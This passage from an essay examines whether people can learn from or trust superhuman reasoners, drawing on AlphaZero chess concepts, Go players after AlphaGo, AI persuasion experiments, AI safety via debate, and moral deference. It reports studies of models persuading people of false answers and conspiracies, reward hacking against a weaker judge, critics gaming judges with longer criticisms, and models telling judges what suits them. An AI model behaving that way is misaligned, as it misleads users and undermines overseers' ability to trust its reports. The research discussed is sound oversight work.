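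The quick successes are also unusual. Quanta Magazine reported on the quasi-Riemann proof partly because experts had explained it, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers fears the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two while no community of people really understands it. None of the three AI results is old enough to have reached Tao's last stage, in which teachers can explain a result to students who are not already experts.

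### Teaching chess champions new ideas

Mathematicians choose which AI proofs to study, and nobody measures what they knew before. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and became much better than any human by playing against itself. The researchers tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

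AlphaZero searches through possible continuations from a position and prefers some to others. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for a small set of these numbers, and a weight for each, that gave a higher weighted total at every step of a preferred continuation than at the same step of a rejected one. They treated each set of weights as a candidate concept. One might track how freely a player's pieces can move, for example, though the method did not produce names for the concepts. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

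They then tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program about the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the student was learning something specific from the concept's examples. They eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts at this stage.

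To remove ideas that people already had, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and again from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This test eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

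| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the pushed pawn exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but had not thought of combining them in this way. After training on this concept, the grandmaster went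 from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the student programs. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players who already search for unobvious ideas every day. They call their results a proof of concept.

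The tests also selected ideas that could be taught, so we can learn little from the results about the rest of AlphaZero's ability. Some rejected candidates were probably useless, but others may have been useful ideas that the student could not learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected familiar concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

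### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more people over a longer period. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that it calculated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. A year later Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost to a stronger version and said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a later program, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a human rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

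Players could soon study with programs of this kind at home. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to judge each one. They found that the moves improved after such programs appeared, and that players tried more new ones. *Computers and chess masters* reports that new moves also became associated with better decisions. It describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that quality changed little until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

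A rise like this could have other causes, such as better training in general. But Shin and colleagues also found that Korean players who could not use the programs during their time in the army did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

It is harder to tell how much the players understood. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017. A player could match them by memorising an opening because the program rates it highly, which is deferring to the program, or by knowing what the move is for, which also helps the player respond when an opponent does something unexpected. Either would raise the average quality of play.

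### Learning without expertise

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether ordinary people, without a professional player's lifetime of practice at one game, could also learn from a machine. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game with ten moves, each of which won or lost points. Players who always took the best immediate reward could score at most 2,000 points, but accepting three losses of 50 points at the start let them reach moves worth 400 points each and score up to 2,650.

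The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had discovered the better strategy in about five minutes of training. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then tried alone.

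In the all-human groups, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed groups, some people in every later generation used it, even though the programs had taken part only in the first, while the other six groups lost it. When the researchers asked players in the mixed groups to describe their approach, 30 to 50 per cent in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. These players could state a reason that nobody had put into words for them. The whole session typically took less than 14 minutes.

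Expertise is therefore not always necessary, but this strategy rests on a single idea, losing a little now to win more later. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without help, but could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. Visible scores also helped, and about 87 per cent of players chose to learn from the best scorer available.

People can learn much harder things when they have more time and someone has prepared the material. In the seventeenth century only a few of the best mathematicians in Europe understood calculus, and teenagers now learn it at school. Generations of mathematicians replaced obscure arguments with clearer ones and worked out what a beginner needed to know first, so students don't have to follow Newton's route. A single listener can't wait generations, but a more capable teacher might prepare the lessons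 much faster.

### Questions that give no score

A speaker with a moral conclusion could use some of the same methods. She could look for the version with the fewest new concepts, begin with people who have thought hard about the subject, and let them explain it to others. She would find it harder to give her listeners a way to check whether they had understood. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's bishop move can test it by playing on, and a mathematician can try the new method on another problem. Someone who has just accepted that a world of mirrors is better than a world of puppies has no similar test.

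There may be weaker kinds of feedback. An explanation might resolve a conflict that had bothered the listener for years, such as Joe's doubts, in Taylor's example, about whether he loved Anne. A listener might also predict what the speaker would say about a new case and then check. A correct prediction would suggest that he had learned the speaker's way of judging, but he could learn a mistaken way just as well.

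Schut and colleagues tested whether each idea was teachable by trying it on an earlier version of AlphaZero before showing it to a person. A reflective self could test moral explanations in a similar way, by trying them on a simulation of the listener, who is its own earlier version, and keeping the ones that worked. In the chess experiment, an explanation worked if the earlier version chose the moves of a program that had proved its strength by winning games. In ethics, the only obvious measure would be whether the simulated listener came to agree, and a reflective self that had gone wrong could use that measure to find the explanations most likely to mislead.

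## Guarding against a skilful argument for a false conclusion

A reflective self that tests explanations on a simulated listener and keeps the ones that work will almost always have a convincing explanation, even for a false conclusion. The real listener may feel certain but have learned very little about whether the conclusion is true. Probability theory gives a simple way to calculate how much the listener has learned.

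### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose Daniel thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague argues for the claim, and Daniel finds the argument convincing. Before acting on it, he should ask how likely she was to convince him if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. He should then divide the first probability by the second and multiply his odds by the result.

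If the chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3. Daniel's odds rise to 3 to 4, and he should now think the claim 43 per cent likely. With a more gifted colleague, the chances might be 0.99 and 0.95. The ratio is then about 1.04, and Daniel should move only from 20 per cent to 21. She is better at putting across true claims but much better at putting across false ones, so he learns almost nothing from her success. She rarely fails, but he would learn more if she did, because his odds should then fall to a fifth of what they were.

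The ratio also depends on what the listener can check, and the danger comes from arguments whose steps they can't check. In the test with the two graphs, a lying prover passes all twenty rounds only about one time in a million, so passing is excellent evidence for the claim, however skilled the prover is.

Daniel might say that his gifted colleague is honest and argues only for claims she has good reason to believe. In that case his evidence is her decision to argue for the claim, and he would have nearly as much evidence if she had just told him her opinion.

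### Refusing the argument

One defence is to ignore such arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes how he came to do this. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote the history of the ancient Near East, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

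He escaped by reading other cranks. They all convinced him, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be false. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. From this, Alexander could estimate that the second number in Daniel's ratio was close to 1 for him in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, and he will not change his mind even if someone shows him a brilliant argument against them that he agrees makes complete sense.

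Alexander limits this policy to subjects he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive. But he thinks most people are right to apply it widely, because any politician or swindler could out-argue them. Suppose a gifted speaker with the same chances of success as Daniel's second colleague presents a listener with 100 strange claims, of which five are true. If she believes whatever convinces her, she will end up with about five new true beliefs and 90 false ones.

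In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, looks at the style of argument instead of the listener's weaknesses. He asks how hard it is to abuse a way of thinking to justify something you had already decided on for other reasons. He writes, "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." He recommends firm moral rules that override clever reasoning, and avoiding incentives that would distort your judgement. For example, he advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI.

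Both defences can also make a listener reject true conclusions. The listener who refuses all 100 strange claims avoids 90 mistakes but misses the five truths. When Mill argued for votes for women in 1867, the idea sounded strange to most members of Parliament, and anyone who followed Alexander's advice about strange beliefs would have ignored him. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, so people who follow his advice would keep whatever beliefs they grew up with. He accepts that people who never learn to refuse arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong. Under Buterin's rules, a listener with a mistaken rule would use it to dismiss the argument that could correct it.

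A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave an example that supports refusing to be persuaded. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law allowing forced sterilisation. The student had found the arguments for such laws very convincing, yet the only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler wrote no opinion, so we don't know whether he had an answer to the arguments or was following his Catholic faith. The example was also picked in hindsight, which makes it easy to find a case where the person who refused was right.

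### How well AI can argue for either side

Daniel's numbers were invented, but psychologists have begun to measure real ones with AI as the speaker. In a hopeful 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence couldn't change such people's minds.

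However, truth may not be the only reason the evidence worked. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to mislead people increased those people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that debunking was on average no more effective than promoting them. But very large changes of mind were more common after debunking, which also had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to post online. The researchers could also reverse the harm.

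Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, though there is usually no correct answer to compare people's opinions with. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinion about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

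Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point. The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

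The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combinations of methods, 30 per cent of claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes as many claims as it can may just make more mistakes. Even so, listeners who are more impressed by such a model have less reason to believe what it says.

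AI can persuade people better than those who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the view they heard, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

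Coaching barely helped the debaters. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A listener who worries about a gifted speaker could therefore ask for one short point at a time.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used questions with correct answers, so its results provide both numbers Daniel needs. Students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The first four were those the student had felt most confident about. The last was one of those the student had felt least confident about, and the AI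 always disagreed with the student's answer.

| Who is arguing | Success if the claim is true | Success if it is false | What 20 per cent should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's first colleague | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Daniel's gifted colleague | 99% | 95% | 21% |
| AI, on the first question | 84% | 57% | 27% |
| AI, on the last question | 76% | 82% | 19% |

The figures for the last question come from the first experiment, and the difference between 76 and 82 per cent could easily be chance. So on questions where the students had little idea of the answer, the AI's success in persuading them was almost no evidence that it was right. On the first question, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the true answer, perhaps because students could compare the argument with things they knew. A conclusion reached after a million years of reflection is likely to resemble the last question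 much more than the first.

Students noticed that an AI adviser was unreliable only when somebody told them the right answers. In the second experiment, students got no feedback after each conversation. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded them 89 per cent of the time, and one that had been right four times persuaded them 90 per cent of the time. The third experiment ended with a question that each student had answered correctly with great confidence. An AI that had been wrong four times talked 48 per cent of students out of the right answer when they had received no feedback, and 21 per cent when they had. Students in the first experiment who knew that the AI was often wrong still couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them. Nobody can supply this kind of feedback about what is ultimately worth wanting, so people would find it hard to learn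 that a reflective self was unreliable.

### Two advocates before a judge

Courts have long dealt with gifted speakers by having another argue the other side. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed doing the same with AI systems too capable for people to evaluate directly. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Each system is rewarded only for winning. The proposal relies on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

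The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose Alice says that the 1,048,576 entries in a ledger add up to a certain total, and Bob says they don't. The judge has no time to add them up, so the two proceed as follows:

1. Alice divides the ledger in half and gives a total for each half.
2. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the total she claimed.
3. Bob chooses the half whose figure he says is wrong.
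4. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one entry is left.
5. The judge looks at that entry.

This takes 20 rounds, so the judge does 20 additions and reads one entry. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the two figures she gives in each round must be wrong, and Bob can trace the error to a single entry. If her total and figures are all correct, Bob can only end at an entry she reported correctly. The judge relies on Bob to find the mistake but can confirm it herself.

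Irving and his co-authors showed that, in theory, debates of this kind can settle the same huge class of questions as Shamir's conversations with an all-powerful prover. They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program given only six dots of each picture. The judge identified 59 per cent of the digits when the dots were chosen at random, and 89 per cent when two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

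### Errors that neither side can find

Bob won the argument over the ledger because he could add up each half. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, which the honest debater knows are wrong without knowing where the error is.

Suppose Alice claims that a 200-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 100-digit primes. Bob has run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says that no number from 2 to 10¹⁰⁰ divides it, then splits this range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. They repeat this with the half he picks. After about 330 rounds, he will almost certainly end with a number that doesn't divide Alice's, and the judge will see that she was right about it. Alice doesn't need to hide the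 factors, because she doesn't know them either.

In this example Bob could show the judge his test instead. In other subjects an honest debater may have no evidence that is so easy to show. An experienced engineer may be sure that a design with 10,000 parts will fail, because all similar designs have failed, and still be unable to name the part that will break.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published one reply, which lets Bob give probabilities. When Alice splits the range, he says each half is about equally likely to contain a factor. Alice must then choose one of his figures and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't do this reliably unless she knows where the factor is, so her trick no longer works. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate without far more computing power than the opponent, but only if the answer doesn't depend on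 very small changes in the probabilities.

That condition excludes some long arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 37 per cent. If each step's chance of error is 1 in 10,000, it is 90 per cent. Few debaters could tell which of those two error rates applied to a given step. A judge might reasonably call such an argument unproven, even if nobody can point to a fault. This refusal is more limited than Alexander's because it applies only to arguments that nobody present can assess, though a million years of thought may produce many of them.

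### What happened when people tried it

In early experiments on debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges got 88 per cent of the answers right, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the debaters could quote from the stories, so some of the gain may have come from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

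Elasky and colleagues therefore showed their AI judges everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five combinations of models, with the judge accepting wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but made no difference in the other two.

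In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once there was a critic, often just summarising the disagreement. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge can't help much and may lead the judge to stop checking.

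Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these debates, and a single critique produced nearly all the benefit. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debaters need many rounds to narrow a long argument down to one step, though two rounds of speeches are far too few to test that.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) rewarded a model for persuading a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning what the judge would believe. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best score rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3 per cent.

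The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. As with the champion debaters, the quantity of argument gave the speaker an advantage regardless of who was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer, although a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real mistake properly.

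The best evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their subject, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

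Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41 to 58 per cent, while the share went from 51 to 49 per cent when a single AI argued for one answer. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Despite these gains, the judges were wrong more than two times in five. An outsider who hears that one judge chose a statement should multiply the odds that it is true by 58/42, or about 1.4. For a weighted vote, the ratio is about 1.9. Both are well below the ratio of 3 for Daniel's first colleague, though Carro and colleagues had made the task hard by including so many people who began with false beliefs.

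The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title implies. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, which may be chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after. Perhaps it was only following the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to hold a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, improved from 50 to 60 per cent.

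Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. When the researchers drew the judges from five different models, those in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often. So a listener who wants help with judging should choose helpers who are unlikely to make the same mistakes as each other.

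### Debates about what matters

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers, because mistakes could not be counted otherwise. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers first recorded the answer each of four models gave consistently and treated it as that model's belief. They then had the models debate 145 of the questions before a weaker AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

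The first result is mildly encouraging if lying means saying what you don't believe. But the winner of such a debate may only be defending an opinion that its training happened to give it. The models also tended to choose the side that would suit the judge described to them, even when they had previously given the opposite answer. A model that does this is unlikely to tell judges anything they don't want to hear.

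Lawyers have more experience of hard questions without an agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, say that a judge must be open to persuasion but must not simply side with the better advocate. They took 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, gave AI judges arguments by stronger and weaker advocates for each side, and measured how much the verdict depended on who was arguing. A listener could try this with a moral question, without knowing the right answer, by having two speakers argue it and then swap sides. If he agrees with the more skilful speaker both times, he should trust neither verdict.

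The two sides in a moral debate could also correct each other's facts, point out contradictions, and explain how an appeal to fear or vanity works before it takes effect. But a moral debate doesn't end, as the dispute over the ledger does, with an entry that anyone can read. If galaxy Joe debated an equally capable opponent about the mirrors, they might narrow their disagreement to whether a world with nobody conscious in it can be good at all. Carlsmith could then say what he thought about that question, which is far more than he could do when he first saw the mirrors, but neither debater could show him that his answer was correct.

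Carlsmith would also need an opponent who really disagreed. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that reflection can lead to different conclusions, he could look for two of his possible reflective selves who had reached opposite ones and would be eager to find each other's mistakes. They might still share any mistake they had both inherited from him.

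## Asking the listener to defer

Carlsmith may never be able to follow galaxy Joe's argument about the mirrors, but he could still accept its conclusion on galaxy Joe's word. Most people rely on someone else's word for their beliefs about distant stars and rare diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a listener might accept a conclusion this way if he already strongly prefers to defer to his more reflective self. How much this exception matters depends on whether it is reasonable to defer on moral questions, and on how many people would do it.

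### Taking a moral view on someone's word

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert ask McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, why moral deference seems strange. She compares two men who defer to their wives. The first feels sure he should turn right but turns left, because his wife has a better sense of direction, and this seems sensible. The second seems odd. He knows the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but he has given it up and tells people it is immoral, because his wife says so.

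In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), McGrath calls the vegetarian's deference pure because his wife has no facts that he lacks. By contrast, if you believe a historian about which Nazi was the worst, you are relying on what she knows about their crimes. Likewise, a listener who believes his reflective self about how much pain a chicken feels is deferring about a fact, and nobody should find that strange.

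Moral deference may seem odd because ethics has no right answers, which would make adopting someone else's moral view like deciding you enjoy a food because your friend does. McGrath replies that ordinary people argue about abortion as if there were a right answer, so this can't be why they find deference odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that we are suspicious of people who defer to someone no better placed than they are. McGrath's example is two people looking out of the same window, who have no reason to ask each other about the weather. If this were the whole explanation, deferring to an adviser a million years ahead of us would not seem odd.

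Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map gives directions. He still finds something wrong with a person who just looks up whether to eat a steak.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, says that such a person lacks understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and judge similar cases, while someone who has only the app's answer that it is wrong to hurt pigs may not know whether it is wrong to hurt fish. Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his act lacks moral worth.

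Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains the trouble with deference. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory and can justify any verdict, but has no moral intuitions and gets all his starting points from the app. Ursula can't explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel understands more, but he lacks something admirable that Ursula has. Howell concludes that the trouble lies in character, because a belief that comes from an app may be unconnected to what the person feels and wants. Hills answers that the connection can come later, and that trusting good advice may be the first step towards it.

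In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, we have a moral duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires us to defer to someone with better judgement. Suppose you are right about a certain kind of question seven times in ten, your adviser is right nine times in ten, and the two of you make mistakes independently. When you disagree about whether an act is wrong, the adviser will be right 79 per cent of the time. If you follow your own view anyway, other people may be harmed as a result.

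Enoch accepts that deference still feels odd. He attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgement, which are about particular good and bad things, not rightness in general. For example, it is easier to pity a hen in a cage than to feel anything when told only that something you do is wrong.

Enoch has the stronger argument when much is at stake, because the hen is no worse off if the person who opens her cage is acting on advice. Hills and Howell both accept that people with poor judgement should often defer, and their objections are mostly about what the person who defers lacks.

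But McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that the real difficulty is finding out that the adviser is right nine times in ten. You can check a weather forecaster by going outside, even if you can't forecast the weather yourself. To judge a moral adviser, you have to use your own moral judgement, and if it is bad, you will tend to pick advisers who share its faults.

### When the adviser is yourself

Howell thinks deferring to your own reflective self is just as odd as deferring to an app or a wife. If you lose your memory and discover that you used to believe your wife's name was Lanie, you should probably believe it again. But if you have forgotten your values and discover that you used to think abortion was wrong, it seems a mistake to readopt the view for that reason. He says the same of a view you learn you will hold in future. He adds that distrust can't explain this, because it would be far-fetched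 to suspect yourself of manipulating you. That is less obviously true of a self who has had a million years to change than of the person you were last year.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. If you are about to drink something and learn that you would refuse it if you knew more, you have a reason not to drink it, even if nobody has told you it is poisoned. Likewise, if you know that reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you have a reason to pursue it now.

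The glass is a convincing example because you already want to live. Your better-informed self's refusal to drink is evidence that the glass contains something you would object to today. Other forecasts are harder to interpret. Suppose a man learns that after ten years in a monastery he would give away his house. He might have come to see how much the money could do for people he already cares about, which would give him a reason to think about giving now, or he might have got used to owning nothing and obeying the abbot.

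Howell draws a similar distinction between questions people take to a priest. A man who believes in honesty and in honouring his parents may ask whether to lie to them about how they brought him up, and the priest helps him weigh values he already has. Howell is much more troubled by someone who asks the priest what to value. So "I would come to think so" is a good reason if the reflective self has worked out what follows from the listener's own concerns, and a weak one if it has picked up new concerns. The listener would also have to trust the reflective self's account of which had happened.

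Bentham's Bulldog adds that if some things are objectively worth caring about, our idealized selves would care about them. That may be so, but they might also care about other things. The listener knows only what his idealized self cares about, and can't infer that it is valuable.

### Earning trust without a shared argument

McGrath suggests one way to recognise a good adviser. If you have often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and have usually come to agree with her after more thought and experience, you have some reason to think she is right where you still disagree. But you would also usually come to agree with a friend who was merely very persuasive.

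A reflective self could get around this with sealed predictions. Before the listener spends a year thinking about 30 moral questions, the self could write down the conclusion he will reach on each and leave the predictions with a neighbour. If it gets 27 right, it knows a good deal about where a year of his thinking leads, but he would still have to trust it about the other 999,999 years.

In a second essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes two more ambitious plans for questions whose answers nobody can check.

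In the plan called the escalating ladder, human philosophers first grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers use the grades to make an AI somewhat better at philosophy than its examiners. That AI then grades the next one, and so on. The ladder works only if people and AIs can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good without being able to do what he did, and graders at every level would need the same ability.

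Bentham's Bulldog admits that at some level it might stop being true. Skill also may not lead to truth, because the best possible follower of Kant and the best possible utilitarian may be equally good philosophers. The essay's remedy is to build several ladders with different AI models and trust the conclusions they share. That would help less if the models had all learned from much the same text.

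Small mistakes could also add up. If each of 20 levels has a 95 per cent chance of preferring an AI that is better to one that only sounds better, the chance that all 20 choose correctly is 36 per cent. A later level might repair an earlier mistake, but it might also have inherited the preference that caused it. Students needed feedback to see that GPT-4.5 was unreliable, and nobody on the ladder can supply that feedback.

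The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, who had discussed methods of persuasion with Carlsmith. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general principles. The developers would see which AIs did best on checkable questions in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. This avoids McGrath's difficulty, because the developers don't need good moral judgement to score the answers to checkable questions.

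Shulman's plan assumes that habits of mind that work on checkable questions also work on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog suggests this could fail because looking for simple theories that fit the data may be enough in science, while ethics may require starting with the right intuitions, which no forecast would test. Forecasting scores also might not single out one AI. Two AIs could make the same forecasts about every eclipse and election but want to do different things with the galaxy, because only one of them thinks pleasure is all that matters.

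Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI would have an easier task if moral truths are only truths about what people would value under certain conditions, since that can be checked. The sealed envelopes would be a small example. But someone would still have to choose the conditions, and people who reflect under different ones may come to value different things. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

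### Do people defer?

Nobody can yet test how people respond to their own reflective selves, but psychologists have studied how they respond to moral advice from AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) divided 642 people into three groups and showed them dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. People who saw only the dilemmas said 72.6 per cent of the time that they would rather have advice from a human expert than from AI. People who also read Appiah's reply and one by GPT-4, with the sources labelled, preferred Appiah's 53.2 per cent of the time. Those who read the replies without labels preferred Appiah's 46.3 per cent of the time.

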